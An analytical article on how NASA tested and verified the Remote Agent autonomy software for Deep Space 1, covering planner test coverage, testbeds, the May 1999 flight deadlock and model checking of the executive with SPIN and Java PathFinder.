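Smith and colleagues sorted the planner's known bugs by type and by how testers had found them. The bugs listed as "other" in this table were found in the 22 interface tests or by chance during development.

| Type of bug | All-values cases | Added by all-pairs cases | Other | Share found by selected cases |
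| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No plan in time | 20 | 12 | 1 | 97% |
| Wrong plan | 37 | 5 | 9 | 82% |
| Interface | 25 | 3 | 24 | 54% |
| Search program | 22 | 5 | 30 | 47% |
| Total | 104 | 25 | 64 | 67% |

The selected cases found 74 of 84 known bugs (88%) for the two kinds of failure that mattered most, a missing plan and a wrong plan. They found only about half of the bugs in the interfaces and the search program. The testers had chosen the parameters to vary the goals and the state of the spacecraft, and some of these bugs probably had little to do with either.

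The 88% figure is probably too high. It excludes undiscovered bugs and may also exclude some that were found late. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues) counts 211 problem reports for the planner in 1998, most of them from the all-pairs method. In 1999, 22 more problems came up outside the formal tests. In the vast majority of these, the planner was working correctly but could not find a plan in time. Yet the table has only one such convergence bug in the "other" column, so it probably omits most of the late ones. If about 20 are missing, the selected cases found roughly 60% of the known convergence bugs, not 97%.

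Some of the late failures came from a change of scenario shortly before the flight, which compressed the planner's tasks into two days. In the six-day version, the planner could usually fit a new task into the slack between others, but in the two-day version it often had to undo earlier choices and try again. Smith and colleagues write in one place that the new goals exposed no new bugs, but in another that the compressed schedule caused new convergence failures. Nayak and colleagues support the second account.

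The all-pairs cases found 25 bugs that the all-values cases had missed, an increase of 24%. Smith and colleagues conclude that the returns probably diminish quickly, so that testing every triple would add even less. They may be right, but they are extrapolating from a single step, and bugs that need three particular values would mostly be absent from the table because the testers had no method designed to find them. The increase was also uneven, at 14% for wrong plans and 60% for missing plans, perhaps because, as Smith and colleagues suggest, the planner tends to run out of time when several constraints interact.

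Cohen and colleagues found that, in one Bellcore module, testing all valid combinations covered no more code than testing all pairs. This gives some support for stopping at pairs in ordinary software, but code coverage is a poor guide to how well a planner has been tested.

### A fault that needed three values

The testers knew of one bug that all-pairs testing had missed. It depended on the time needed to start the ion engine, the time left before the next session of asteroid pictures, and the length of the turn from the engine's heading to the first asteroid. The developers found it by luck while putting the software together.

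Suppose, for example, that the planner fails when the start-up and the turn together take almost exactly as long as the time left. A tester who tries three values of each quantity has 27 combinations, and an all-pairs set may include only nine of them. Even the full 27 might all miss the narrow range in which the planner fails, because the three quantities are continuous. Smith and colleagues note that an equation relating the quantities would identify the values to test. The tester gets such an equation from the domain model, which the all-pairs method ignores.

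The test values also covered too narrow a range. The longest turn in the tests was 20 minutes, but Nayak and colleagues report that real turns could take more than an hour. No combination of the chosen values could have tested these longer turns.

These gaps became clear too late for the testers to build a new suite around the two-day scenario, so they concentrated on whether the planner could always produce a new plan after a fault. A fault could happen at any moment, so the new plan might have to start at any time. The testers went through the domain model by hand and found 25 boundary times at which the plan's structure would change. They then ran 88 cases with plans starting at, near or between these times.

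These cases revealed two new bugs. From the results, the testers calculated that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5% of all possible start times, or about 14 minutes of a two-day scenario. They considered such a failure extremely unlikely but prepared procedures for continuing the experiment if it happened.

The testers could get so precise a figure from 88 cases because they had reason to think that the planner would behave in much the same way at every start time between two boundaries, so they could apply one result to many start times. If they had picked 88 start times at random and seen no failures, the $3/n$ rule would have given an upper bound on the failure rate no lower than 3.4%. The estimate therefore depends on whether they found all the boundaries that mattered. It also covers only the start time, in a scenario whose other features they had already fixed.

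### Where the testers' time went

The testers received a new release every six to eight weeks and ran the full suite on it. Smith and colleagues give the effort for one such cycle:

| Task | Work-weeks |
| --- | --- |
| Updating and debugging the cases and tools | 3.0 |
| Running the cases and the automatic checks | 0.1 |
| Reviewing the results | 1.5 |
| Filing bug reports | 0.5 |
| Confirming that bugs were fixed | 0.5 |
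| Total | 5.6 |

Running the tests took half a day of a person's time. The testers did nearly all the other work by hand because they had not managed to automate it, and this limited them to about ten cases per working day.

More than half the testing effort went into keeping up with the domain model and the planner's input files, which changed with almost every release, sometimes without notice. The testers could usually adapt their tools in a day or two, but they took much longer to discover undocumented changes. In the meantime, some cases ran with the wrong inputs and could produce false passes or failures, so the testers had to run and analyse them again.

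They found two ways to reduce this work. Engineers often added a parameter to the model just to pass a value from one constraint to another. Marking these parameters as private kept them out of the input files and cut the number of disruptive changes from 30 to 10. The testers also had the executive's own code write the file describing the starting state, so the file was always in the current format.

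The checkers could establish that a case had failed but not why. If 50 cases produced no plan, the cause could be one bug or 50, and the testers had to make a first diagnosis before they could file a useful report. They could examine the part of a wrong plan that broke a rule, but when there was no plan, they had to read the record of the search and compare it with the records of similar cases that had succeeded. Smith and colleagues mention an idea of Steve Chien's that might have helped. He let a planner ignore the constraints blocking it, so that the analyst had a faulty plan to examine.

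Bernard and colleagues put the effort of testing the whole Remote Agent at four half-time engineers for six months, or about 52 work-weeks. They also write that the planner tests were repeated for six releases. At 5.6 weeks per release, the planner tests would have taken about 34 weeks, or two-thirds of the total.

With so little capacity, the testers kept to variations of the scenarios they expected to fly. This gave them good reason to trust the planner close to those scenarios, but very little with other sets of goals. Testing this way can be sensible for a space mission, because the operators control the goals and normally settle them well in advance. It works less well when the goals change at the last minute, as they did here.

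### Reliability and coverage

The tests gave the managers of Deep Space 1 enough confidence to let the experiment go ahead, but Smith and colleagues write that they had "no objective measure of the delivered reliability". They thought their coverage probably had gaps, but could not measure those either. The $3/n$ rule did not help, because their 270 or so cases were not a sample of normal use. The planner produced no faulty plans in flight, but it made only a handful, so the flight added little evidence.

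Smith and colleagues believed that better coverage measures would help, but they knew of none for planners. Testers of expert systems could work backwards through the rules to find inputs that should lead to different diagnoses. A planner has a far larger range of inputs and outputs and a more complicated search between them, and the researchers did not see how to work backwards through it to get a reasonable number of test cases.

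Their simplest proposal was to count the constraints that a set of tests exercises. A good suite would use every constraint at least once in each of its forms. The plan checker already did part of this by generating simple measures of which constraints and requirements the tests had exercised (NASA Tech Briefs, 2001). But the testers had chosen their cases without such a measure, and a list of exercised constraints does not show whether the tests covered the difficult combinations.

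Another proposal was for a program to analyse the domain model and find goals that compete with each other, so that testers could try only the combinations that cause different kinds of conflict. If goals A and B both use power, for example, one test would overload the supply with several A goals, another with several B goals, and a third with a mixture. Smith was working on this, and Muscettola was working on a way to choose start times from the amount of slack in a plan, which would automate the team's manual search for boundary times.

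A high score on any of these measures would not prove that a test suite finds most of the bugs. Smith and colleagues suggest checking this by planting faults in a planner and counting how many each suite detects. The result would depend on whether the planted faults resembled real ones. Smith and colleagues also say that establishing that suites with higher coverage tend to find more bugs would require data from several planners.

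They estimated the work needed to test the planner on a much wider range of goals. With up to three goals of each type, the tests would need about 140 parameters. All-pairs testing would take 175 cases with three values per parameter, or 337 with five. The all-values method would take 884 and 1,700 respectively, because its number of cases grows in proportion to the number of parameters. At ten cases per working day, 337 cases would take about seven weeks and 1,700 about 34 weeks.

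Many of these cases would be impossible to solve, such as those with two goals that can never be achieved together. Whenever the planner failed on one, someone would have to work out whether a valid plan existed. Deciding whether an arbitrary set of goals is achievable is at least as hard as planning, although a simple program could reject the obvious contradictions.

Before the flight, Smith, Millar and colleagues (1999) argued in *Validation and verification of the remote agent for spacecraft autonomy* that testing selected scenarios and validating the model would "scale up" to missions that make full use of autonomy. The later estimates support this for the number of test cases, but are less encouraging about the work of diagnosing failures, which would grow with every failed case unless engineers could automate it.

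## Test hardware, rehearsals and the flight of May 1999

Most of the planner tests ran on ordinary workstations, without the rest of the agent. The team also had to check whether the complete agent would work on the spacecraft's 20 MHz computer, which it had to share with the regular flight software. Spare spacecraft hardware was the natural place to test this, but the rest of the Deep Space 1 project needed it too, and it could not run faster than real time. The team completed only ten tests in four weeks on one of these hardware testbeds.

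### A pyramid of testbeds

Nayak and colleagues dealt with the shortage by arranging their tests as a pyramid. They ran a great many scenarios at the bottom, on low-*fidelity* testbeds that only roughly resembled the spacecraft, and very few at the top, on hardware that closely matched it. The test counts in this table come from Bernard and colleagues.

| Testbed | Processor | Stand-in for the spacecraft | Formal tests |
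| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unix workstations | About 35 times as fast as the spacecraft's | The team's own simulators | 269 planner tests on each of six releases |
| Babybed and Radbed | Babybed about 7 times as fast, Radbed the same as the spacecraft's | The team's own simulators | Over 300 on each of six releases |
| Papabed | Same as the spacecraft's | The project's official simulators | 10, run once |
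| Hotbench | Same as the spacecraft's | Spare flight hardware and official simulators | 10 on each of two releases |
| DS1 Testbed | Same as the spacecraft's | Spare flight hardware and official simulators | 2 on the final release |

The lower testbeds saved time in two ways. Their faster processors shortened the planner's searches, so an hour of planning on the spacecraft's processor would take about nine minutes on a Babybed. The team's simulators could also skip periods when nothing was happening, which let the team run the whole six-day scenario in less than an hour. They could not do this on the upper testbeds, where the agent was connected to the real flight software.

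The team's simulators were crude, reproducing little more than the messages that the flight software would send and the delay before each reply. But this was enough to test how the agent responded to hundreds of situations, and 110 of the tests checked how Livingstone, the fault-diagnosis module, handled the most likely failures. An automated tool set up each scenario, stopped it at the right moment and stored the logs, so the team could run tests unattended overnight. The full set took about a week to run, and people needed much longer to analyse the results.

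On Papabed, the team tested the faults that were most likely or would do the most damage. They reserved the two testbeds with real hardware for scenarios without unexpected faults, checks of timing and performance, and a few safety requirements. A single fault could take most of a day to test in real time. For example, testing a thruster failure during a turn meant waiting at least six hours, because the spacecraft's first turn came about six hours into the scenario and the team had no efficient way to write a shorter scenario.

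### Which results carried over

The pyramid works only if results from the testbeds at the bottom also hold on those at the top. Nayak and colleagues expected them to hold because the agent communicated with the flight software through the same interface, with the same range of possible replies, on every testbed. For example, if the agent orders the camera off and receives a reading that the camera is still on, its reasoning depends on that reading, and a simulator can send the same reading as a real switch.

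The argument is strongest for the planner, which takes in a problem, searches, and returns a plan, and hardly depends on the timing of outside events. The team still repeated some workstation tests on the Babybed to confirm that the planner gave the same results and ran fast enough there.

Formal tests on Papabed seemed to support the argument, since six scenarios with faults revealed no new bugs. (Bernard and colleagues describe only these six, although they give a total of ten for Papabed.) But six clean tests are weak evidence, because even if 39% of such scenarios had gone wrong, six chosen at random would all have passed one time in 20.

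The developers had also removed many of the problems that these tests might have found. Each time they moved the agent to a testbed more like the spacecraft, they found that some low-level function was missing or did not behave as Lisp, the agent's programming language, required. They often had to change the executive's models too. They often fixed these bugs without filing a report, and the interfaces were identical partly because the developers had spent months making them so.

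Timing could not carry over in the same way, because the executive's concurrent tasks may interleave differently on different machines. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, add that the operating system and other running tasks can affect the order. The team had changed how Lisp switched between tasks because the original method relied on frequent interruptions from outside, which broke the flight software's design rules. The new method used a less frequent signal.

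Only the upper testbeds came close to the spacecraft's timing, and the team reached them late. The agent first ran with the real flight software in November 1998, a month after launch. It was ready for the Hotbench in March 1999 and for the DS1 Testbed in April, a month before the flight. The team made only 22 formal test runs on these two testbeds.

### How many bugs the tests found

The published bug counts differ. Nayak and colleagues report that the team found and fixed over 800 bugs in six months. Bernard and colleagues count 580 problem reports in the two years to April 1999, a few of which were only reminders or change requests. Havelund and colleagues, who worked in a separate software engineering group at NASA Ames, report 100 to 200 bugs over 18 months.

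The lowest figure can't be the total, because the planner alone had more reports than that in 1998. The best-documented figure is 580, which Bernard and colleagues break down by component. Their 233 reports for the planner match the combined count Nayak and colleagues give for 1998 and 1999. The figure of 800 may include bugs that developers fixed without a report, but Nayak and colleagues do not say how they arrived at it.

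Of the 580 bug reports, 91 came in the last four months. That is about 23 a month, the same as the average for the previous 21 months. New reports should have become rarer if testing had been using up the remaining bugs. Bernard and colleagues attribute the steady rate partly to the late start of work with the real flight software. That is plausible, but it also means the team had only begun to find the bugs that running with the flight software would expose.

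### When fixing a bug is the greater risk

Until the end of 1998, the developers fixed the bugs they found. From January 1999, they had to take each proposed fix to a board of senior team members, who examined the lines of code that would change and voted on whether to allow the fix. Closer to the flight, the Deep Space 1 project added its own board.

The team's board rejected 18 of the 66 requests it received: ten of the first 46, two of the next ten, and six of the last ten. Nayak and colleagues write that the rejection rate rose steadily, but their figures show a jump only in the last ten requests.

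Fixing a known bug in a spacecraft's software can be riskier than leaving it alone, because the fix can introduce a new bug, and the team no longer had time to repeat all the tests. If a known bug had a 0.5% chance of spoiling the run, and a hurried fix had a 2% chance of spoiling it in some other way, fixing the bug would be four times as risky as leaving it. Thorough retesting might reduce the 2% to almost nothing, but another round of ten tests on the Hotbench could take four weeks.

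Operators can also plan around a known bug. The team often left the code unchanged and restricted the scenario so that the bug would not come up. This worked because they knew almost exactly what the agent would be doing in flight. This approach would be harder with an agent that had to accept new goals every week, because someone would have to check each new set against a growing list of restrictions.

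### The disabling command and the rehearsals

A single command from either the operators or the spacecraft's own fault protection could disable the agent completely, so the project's managers did not have to believe that it was free of bugs. The operators could not always act quickly. Rayman (1999), in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log*, a public diary by the mission's chief engineer, gives the round trip for a radio signal that week as over 13.5 minutes. While the spacecraft was photographing asteroids, the operators could not communicate with it at all and had to rely on the fault protection.

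The team set the agent to react to faults slightly sooner than the fault protection would. If the agent repaired a fault in time, the fault protection would do nothing. Otherwise, it would shut the agent down and deal with the fault itself.

Nayak and colleagues concluded that the agent could then endanger the spacecraft in only two ways, by using too much memory, processor time or radio capacity, or by sending a harmful command. They tested the first by making the agent run a script designed to use up these resources. For the second, engineers read through the commands the agent issued in normal scenarios, and a program checked them against the flight rules.

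The test for excessive resource use was more convincing than reading the commands from normal scenarios, because it created the dangerous condition and showed what happened. Those commands provided little evidence about what the agent would do after an unexpected fault, when it would issue commands that no engineer had read. The spacecraft's safety would then depend mainly on the fault protection.

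The team also held two rehearsals with the operators, using the Hotbench in place of the spacecraft. In the first, they practised starting the agent and ran the opening hours of the 12-hour scenario, which involved no on-board planning. In the second, they went through the whole two-day scenario, with breaks between the important events.

The rehearsals tested people, procedures and display software as much as the agent. They revealed some shortcomings in the displays, which the team corrected. One display still could not handle missing data from the spacecraft, and during the flight it incorrectly showed the agent's progress through its plan.

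### The first run

The project had set aside three weeks for the experiment, starting on 10 May. On 6 May, an unrelated problem put the spacecraft into its safe mode, and the operators needed about a week to recover it. They also took back the third week to prepare for an asteroid encounter in July. With only one week left, the managers dropped the 12-hour scenario, which was supposed to build confidence, and went straight to the two-day one.

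This decision is at least as easy to explain by the schedule as by trust in the agent, though Nayak and colleagues call it strong evidence that the project already had that trust. The two-day run covered more of the objectives, and the managers could stop it at any time.

At 11:04 a.m. California time on Monday 17 May, a message from the spacecraft confirmed that the run had started. The planner began its first search, and the team saw on a simple graph of its progress that it was backtracking much more than it had in a test on Papabed the day before. They had expected the two searches to be practically identical.

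The planner nevertheless produced a correct plan. The team later traced the difference to the file listing the asteroids to photograph, which differed between the spacecraft and Papabed, so the planner had a slightly different problem to solve. Nayak and colleagues present this as proof that the planner could handle a late change of goals. The planner did succeed, but the team had run a final test with the wrong input, and nobody noticed until the agent was in control.

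Bernard and colleagues admit that they felt uneasy when the planner did something they had not seen in tests, and that critics objected to autonomous software for exactly this reason. They answer that the combination of pictures was new, but that tests had covered the steps for each individual picture. This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because some of the planner's worst failures on the ground had come from combinations.

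Later that day, the operators' first simulated fault took effect. The agent tried to turn off the camera but received false readings that it was still on. After several more attempts, the agent made a new plan that allowed for the camera's power use. Rayman calls the fault a surprise for the agent, but the team had already rehearsed it as part of the two-day scenario.

The agent then turned the spacecraft towards each asteroid, took the pictures and started the ion engine. At about 7:00 on Tuesday morning, 20 hours into the run, the team realised that the agent had not turned the engine off. The executive had stopped carrying out the plan because two of its tasks were each waiting for the other.

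Normally, if the agent can't repair a fault, the executive puts the spacecraft into a standby state. This time the fault was in the executive itself, so the engine kept running. The spacecraft was in no danger, and the operators chose to investigate before stopping anything. They used simple commands, which the executive still accepted, to learn more about its state.

They ended the run late on Tuesday afternoon. According to Rayman, the engine then shut down on a back-up command that the agent had issued when it turned the engine on. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's press release *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) gives the length of the run as 29 hours, but the executive was blocked for at least the last nine.

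The same press release credits the agent with providing all the clues needed to diagnose the bug. Bernard and colleagues explain that the agent sent a message to the ground for each significant event. The team could tell from these messages that the agent was still running, that it had not abandoned its plan, and that more than one missing command was involved. The people on the ground were able to diagnose the bug within a day because the developers had designed the agent to report what it was doing.

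### Why the tests had not revealed the deadlock

The deadlock had not occurred in more than 300 hours of full-system testing. As shown earlier, 300 hours without a failure are compatible with a chance of failure of up to 18% in the next 20 hours. A failure after 20 hours in flight was therefore unlikely but not astonishing, even if the timing on the spacecraft matched that on the testbed.

Nicola Muscettola, one of the agent's developers, said in the JPL release that the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing the bug. If each run had been as likely to deadlock as the flight, the upper bound on that chance would be 0.1%. But most of the runs must have been on the lower testbeds, where the timing was different. If the 3,000 include the roughly 1,600 planner tests on workstations, more than half could not have shown the bug, which was in the executive.

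### Flying again with the bug

The first run had met about 70% of the experiment's objectives. The team wrote a patch for the bug and designed a six-hour scenario to cover the remaining 30%. They tested both overnight on Papabed in about ten hours. On Wednesday, they proposed the new run to the project's managers, who accepted the scenario but refused to send the patch because it had not been tested enough.

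The managers followed the same reasoning as the change boards. The patch was also unusually hard to test because the bug had never appeared on the ground, so a few successful runs with the patch would have looked just like successful runs without it. To show that the patch worked, the team would have had to force the two tasks into the order that triggered the bug or analyse the code.

Nayak and colleagues judged a repeat of the deadlock very unlikely, based on their experience with the ground testbeds. The estimated risk depends heavily on whether the ground tests are included. With them, there was one failure in about 320 hours of testing and flight, which implies roughly a 2% chance of another in six hours; the flight alone had one failure in 20 hours, which implies about 26%. The lower figure is right only if the testbeds had the same timing as the spacecraft, and the failure had just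 given the team a reason to doubt this.

Flying again was still sensible despite a 26% chance that the deadlock would return. The team had prepared a procedure for achieving most of the objectives even if it did, and another blocked executive would probably have taken some time from an experiment that was about to end anyway.

The second run began on the morning of Friday 21 May. The deadlock did not return, but when the agent prepared to start the ion engine, it never received a message confirming one of the preparatory steps, so its estimate of the engine's state no longer matched the real state. It correctly responded by stopping the start-up and continuing with the rest of its plan, so the planned thrusting did not take place.

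By February 2000, Bernard and colleagues had still not found the cause of the lost message. They had known that the agent was vulnerable to such losses and that the flight software could prevent the problem by repeating its readings at intervals, but they had considered that fix beyond the scope of the experiment.

The agent correctly handled the three simulated faults in the second run. It reset an electronic unit that had stopped communicating, traced a suspicious reading to a faulty sensor rather than the device itself, and switched to a different control mode when a thruster appeared to be stuck closed.

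### What "100%" meant

JPL, Nayak and colleagues, and Bernard and colleagues all state that the experiment met 100% of its objectives. In his log for 23 May, Rayman reports the same figure and also mentions the missed thrusting. He explains that the second attempt was unnecessary because the agent had started the engine earlier in the week.

The project required a formal list of objectives for each of its 12 new technologies. The planner had to generate plans on board, reject low-priority goals that could not be achieved, and make a new plan after a failure. The executive had to carry out plans and keep the spacecraft in required states despite faults. Livingstone had to confirm that commands had worked and to detect and repair failures. The team could count each objective as met once the agent had done it a single time, even if the agent did not finish a scenario or run for a given time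 without failing.

Rayman used percentages in the same way for the other technologies. In his log for 15 May, he wrote that seven of them had completed 100% of their planned basic testing. The percentage measures how much of the test programme the engineers completed, so a technology could reach 100% after failing several times.

By this standard the claim seems fair, though one detail is unclear. One of the executive's objectives was to carry out plans made on the ground as well as on board. The cancelled 12-hour run would have done this, and Nayak and colleagues do not say which of the two later runs did it instead.

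The flight was valuable as a demonstration. Before it, a sceptic could doubt that a planner could work on a spacecraft's processor, or that an agent could diagnose a fault and make a new plan millions of miles from Earth. A single success is enough to answer these doubts, provided that it is genuine. The faults were simulated and the team had practised them, but the agent still had to respond to them without help.

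The executive ran for about 26 hours in total and deadlocked once, which is too little data for an operator to judge whether the agent is reliable enough to use. If such failures occur at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about one every 1,000 hours to one every five hours.

The result also depended heavily on luck. If the two tasks had run in a slightly different order on Tuesday morning, the first run might have finished on schedule. The experiment would have looked much better, but the executive would still have contained the same bug. Muscettola cited the deadlock as an example of why the team tested the software in space as well as on the ground. Real conditions can expose faults that testbeds miss, but one short flight can easily miss a rare fault too.

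### An experiment, not flight software

Havelund and colleagues point out that the Remote Agent was officially a flight experiment, so it did not have to meet the testing standards for flight software. This was consistent with the purpose of Deep Space 1, which NASA set up to try out risky new technologies so that later missions could use them (Rayman, Varghese and colleagues, 1999, *Results from the Deep Space 1 Technology Validation Mission*).

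The exemption was reasonable because the spacecraft did not depend on the agent. The operators chose a quiet part of the voyage, limited the agent to a few devices and could take back control with one command. They needed good evidence that this command and the fault protection worked, but much less evidence about the agent. Even a failure of the agent would be useful, because experiments are flown partly to find out what goes wrong.

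A mission that relied on the agent would need stronger evidence. Bernard and colleagues suggest that the executive and Livingstone would be best suited to on-board use in critical phases such as entering orbit around a planet. But the executive was the part that deadlocked, and a spacecraft that must fire its engine on time can't wait nine hours for people on the ground to work out why its software has stopped.

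They acknowledge that their testing was weakest here. With limited resources, they concentrated on testing the models of the spacecraft and expected this to test the general-purpose programs underneath as well. This approach is reasonable for code that has worked unchanged for years with many different models, but parts of the executive were new. For later missions, they recommend checking these programs thoroughly before anyone builds models for them, and using mathematical methods to check the concurrent parts, where a fault can stay hidden through years of ordinary tests.

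## Model checking the Remote Agent

Two years before the flight, a software engineering group at NASA Ames had used a mathematical method called *model checking* on part of the executive. In model checking, a program searches every reachable state of a finite model for a violation of a *property*, a precise statement about behaviour that must hold in every run. The group found several faults, including one of the same kind as the later deadlock.

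### How a model checker works

An engineer first writes the model, which defines what a state consists of, where the system starts, and which moves lead from one state to another. A tutorial by Pecheur and Visser (2000) used a small example in which two tasks share a lock. Suppose the lock controls a camera. Each task is idle, waiting for the camera or using it, and the lock is free or taken. An idle task may start waiting at any time. A waiting task may take the lock if it is free, and a task that finishes with the camera frees the lock and becomes idle again.

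This gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations, but if both tasks start idle, they can reach only eight of them. None of the eight has both tasks using the camera, so the tasks never use it at the same time in the model.

Other properties concern the order of events. Engineers write them in *temporal logic*, which adds symbols such as $\Box$, "at every moment from now on", and $\Diamond$, "now or at some later moment". The property that task 1 always gets the camera after asking for it is

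$$\Box\,(\mathrm{Waiting}_1 \rightarrow \Diamond\,\mathrm{Using}_1)$$

The model violates this property because task 2 can keep taking the camera, freeing it and requesting it again forever while task 1 waits. A model checker would return this sequence of states as a *counterexample*. Chan (1998) explains in *Model Checking Large Software Specifications* that a counterexample may lead engineers to change the specification, the model or the property. If the real scheduler serves tasks in turn, for example, the fault is in the model, which should include that rule.

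The checker looks for violations by starting from the initial states and applying every allowed move. It can cover so many orderings because it stores the states it has visited and explores each only once. Two ten-step tasks can be interleaved in 184,756 orders, but if a state records only how far each task has got, there are only 11 × 11 = 121 states. Data that the tasks share will add more states, because the order in which the tasks change it can matter.

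Unlike a tester who runs the real program, a model checker controls the order in which steps run. According to Pecheur, it can also return to an earlier state and try a different step without restarting the run. It finds an order that occurs once in a million runs on the real hardware as easily as a common one.

### The 1997 study

The Ames group used SPIN, a model checker from Bell Labs. Holzmann (1997), who wrote SPIN, traces it to programs of the early 1980s for verifying communication protocols. In April and May 1997, the group applied SPIN to the executive's core services, which keep concurrent tasks from interfering with each other.

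One task may need the camera on while another tries to turn it off. A task must lock a state it needs in a table before bringing that state about. A database records the spacecraft's actual state, and a background program called the *daemon* compares the table with the database whenever either changes. If a locked state no longer holds, perhaps because the camera has failed, the daemon must interrupt the tasks that depend on it.

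Havelund and colleagues reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp to a 500-line model in PROMELA, SPIN's modelling language. They kept the operations on the lock table, left out most other details, and included only a few tasks and lockable states. They then checked two properties. One was that a task releases all its locks before it ends. The other was that if a locked state breaks, every task relying on it eventually ends, either by itself or because the daemon stops it:

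$$\Box\,(\mathrm{StateBroken} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\mathrm{TasksInformed})$$

SPIN searched between 3,000 and 200,000 states, depending on the version of the model, and took at most 20 seconds. The group found five errors. One broke the rule about releasing locks, three broke the rule about interrupting tasks, and one only made some code run twice.

The fault in releasing locks occurred only when the daemon interrupted a task that was already releasing one. The developers had foreseen that the daemon might interrupt a task and had made sure that the task would still release its locks, but they had not protected the release code itself. A task interrupted while running that code ended with the lock still in place.

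Building the model took about 12 person-weeks over six calendar weeks, and checking it took one more week. (Pecheur gives 1.5 work-months for the modelling, which matches the six calendar weeks but not the 12 person-weeks.) Together, modelling and checking were equal to about a quarter of the 52 work-weeks spent testing the whole Remote Agent, even though the group had covered only part of the executive.

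The executive's programmers thought that the study had found errors they would probably have missed otherwise, including a major design flaw. Havelund (2001), in *Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN*, makes the same claim without the "probably". Nobody left the errors in place to see whether tests would reveal them, but the flight provided a similar trial for one of them. The same error in another part of the executive went undetected through more than 300 hours of full-system testing.

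### The missed signal

The daemon slept until an event signalled a change in the lock table or the database. Events could also occur while it was awake, so the developers gave each kind of event a counter that went up with every signal. Before going to sleep, the daemon compared the counters' total with the total it had noted earlier. If the total had changed, it ran its checks again.

This protects the daemon except in the gap between the comparison and going to sleep. If a signal arrives in that gap, the counter goes up after the daemon has already checked it, so the daemon goes to sleep anyway. Until the next change wakes it, the tasks that rely on the broken state keep running.

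In flight, the same mistake affected two tasks, A and B, that depended on each other. Task A waits for event 1 and then signals event 2, while task B signals event 1 and then waits for event 2. Suppose both counters are at zero and each task has noted that value.

| Step | What happens | Event 1 counter | Asleep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A compares its note with the event 1 counter and finds no new event, so its next instruction is to sleep | 0 | Neither |
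| 2 | B signals event 1, but A is not yet asleep, so the signal does not wake it | 1 | Neither |
| 3 | B finds no new event 2 and goes to sleep | 1 | B |
| 4 | A goes to sleep | 1 | A and B |

Only B can signal event 1 and only A can signal event 2, so neither task ever wakes up.

If B had sent its signal just before step 1, A would have seen the new count and carried on. If B had sent it after A fell asleep, the signal would have woken A. The gap between step 1 and A falling asleep may last only a few instructions, so a signal will rarely arrive in it during a test, but a model checker routinely tries that timing.

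The remedy is to put the code that makes the comparison and puts A to sleep into a *critical section*, a stretch of code that the scheduler may not interrupt. B's signal must then come either before the comparison, so that A reads the new count, or after A has fallen asleep, so that the signal wakes A. The critical section has to end when A falls asleep, or B could never run. The Ames group had suggested this remedy for the daemon in 1997.

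Havelund and colleagues give two reasons why their study did not prevent the failure. They set out to evaluate the technology and had neither the mandate nor the resources to check the whole executive. The developers also wrote the faulty code after the study ended.

The date of the code matters more, because even a complete check in 1997 would have missed a fault that did not yet exist. Checking the new code would have required another hand-made model, whereas the planner's testers could rerun their cases on each release. But once the developers knew the pattern, they could have searched for it without a model checker, by finding every instruction in the new code that puts a task to sleep and checking whether the comparison before it was in the same critical section.

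### A weekend with the source code

On Friday 21 May 1999, the day of the second run, the Remote Agent's developers gave the Ames group the executive's source code and challenged them to find the fault. The group gave itself until Monday, when the developers would be back from mission control.

Some of the group read the code on Friday afternoon and extracted about 700 suspect lines. On Saturday afternoon, they gave these lines to their colleagues and explained how the code was organised, but not where they suspected the fault. The colleagues spent most of their time working out the Lisp, then wrote a small model of it in Java. By Sunday morning, the checker had reported a deadlock, which turned out to be the one that had occurred in flight.

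They wrote the model in Java because the group had developed Java PathFinder after the 1997 study. Java PathFinder translated Java into PROMELA so that SPIN could check it, which would save engineers weeks of translating by hand. Java PathFinder could not read the executive's Lisp, but the relevant part was so small that writing the Java model took two hours according to Havelund and colleagues, or three according to Pecheur.

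The group had to simplify the event counters, because a counter that can rise forever has infinitely many values and the model checker's search might never end. In the Java model, the counter went from 0 to 1 to 2 and back to 0. Three signals in a row left it unchanged, so a task that compared it with a value saved earlier would miss all three. The model could therefore deadlock in a way that the real program could not, and the group had not proved that the simplification was harmless.

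They later built a tool that makes such simplifications automatically. It replaces the numbers with true-or-false facts, such as whether a task's note equals the counter. If the tool cannot determine whether a fact is still true after a step, the checker tries both possibilities. The simplified program can therefore do everything the original can and perhaps more, so the simplification may cause false alarms but will not cause the checker to miss a real violation.

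Havelund and colleagues wanted to know whether their methods could have found the fault before the flight. The weekend experiment is weak evidence that they could have, because the group already knew there had been a failure involving communication between a planner process and an executive process. Members of both teams also recognised the pattern from 1997, which greatly narrowed the search.

Lowry, in *Software Construction and Analysis Tools for Future Space Missions*, puts the subsystem at 10,000 lines, so the people reading the code had already set aside 93% of it before the model checker ran. If they had not known of a failure, they might have had to model all of it. At the rate Lowry gives for 1997, 30 lines per person per day, this would have taken one person more than 330 working days.

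The checker was still useful for confirming the suspicion. Someone reading the code who notices a gap between a comparison and a wait may not be sure that the tasks can run in the harmful order, and a counterexample shows one way they can. The 1997 study is better evidence that model checking can find such faults in advance, because the group was not working from a known failure.

The group took on a similar challenge from Honeywell, whose aircraft operating system DEOS had a fault in how it divided time between programs that Honeywell's tests had not revealed. Lowry reports that the group found the fault without knowing any details, but here too they knew it existed. In a fairer trial, the group would receive several subsystems without being told which, if any, were faulty.

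### Translating Livingstone's models

In both studies of the executive, the hardest part was turning the code into a model. This was much easier for Livingstone, the fault-diagnosis module, because it already worked from a finite model of the spacecraft. *From Livingstone to SMV*, by Pecheur and Simmons, describes a program that automatically translates Livingstone models for SMV, a model checker from Carnegie Mellon University.

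They give the example of a valve with two normal modes, open and closed, and two faulty ones, stuck open and stuck closed. The flow through it can be off, low, nominal or high, and the command can be "open", "close" or none. When the valve is closed, the flow must be off. If a closed valve receives the command to open, it may open or enter either faulty mode, because Livingstone's models allow a component to fail at any time. The translator turns this into the rule

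$$\mathrm{mode}=\mathrm{closed} \,\wedge\, \mathrm{cmd}=\mathrm{open} \;\rightarrow\; \mathrm{next\ mode} \in \{\mathrm{open},\ \mathrm{stuck\ open},\ \mathrm{stuck\ closed}\}$$

It also translates the properties the engineer wants to check, and converts the names in any counterexample back into those of the original model. The engineer does not have to write in SMV's language.

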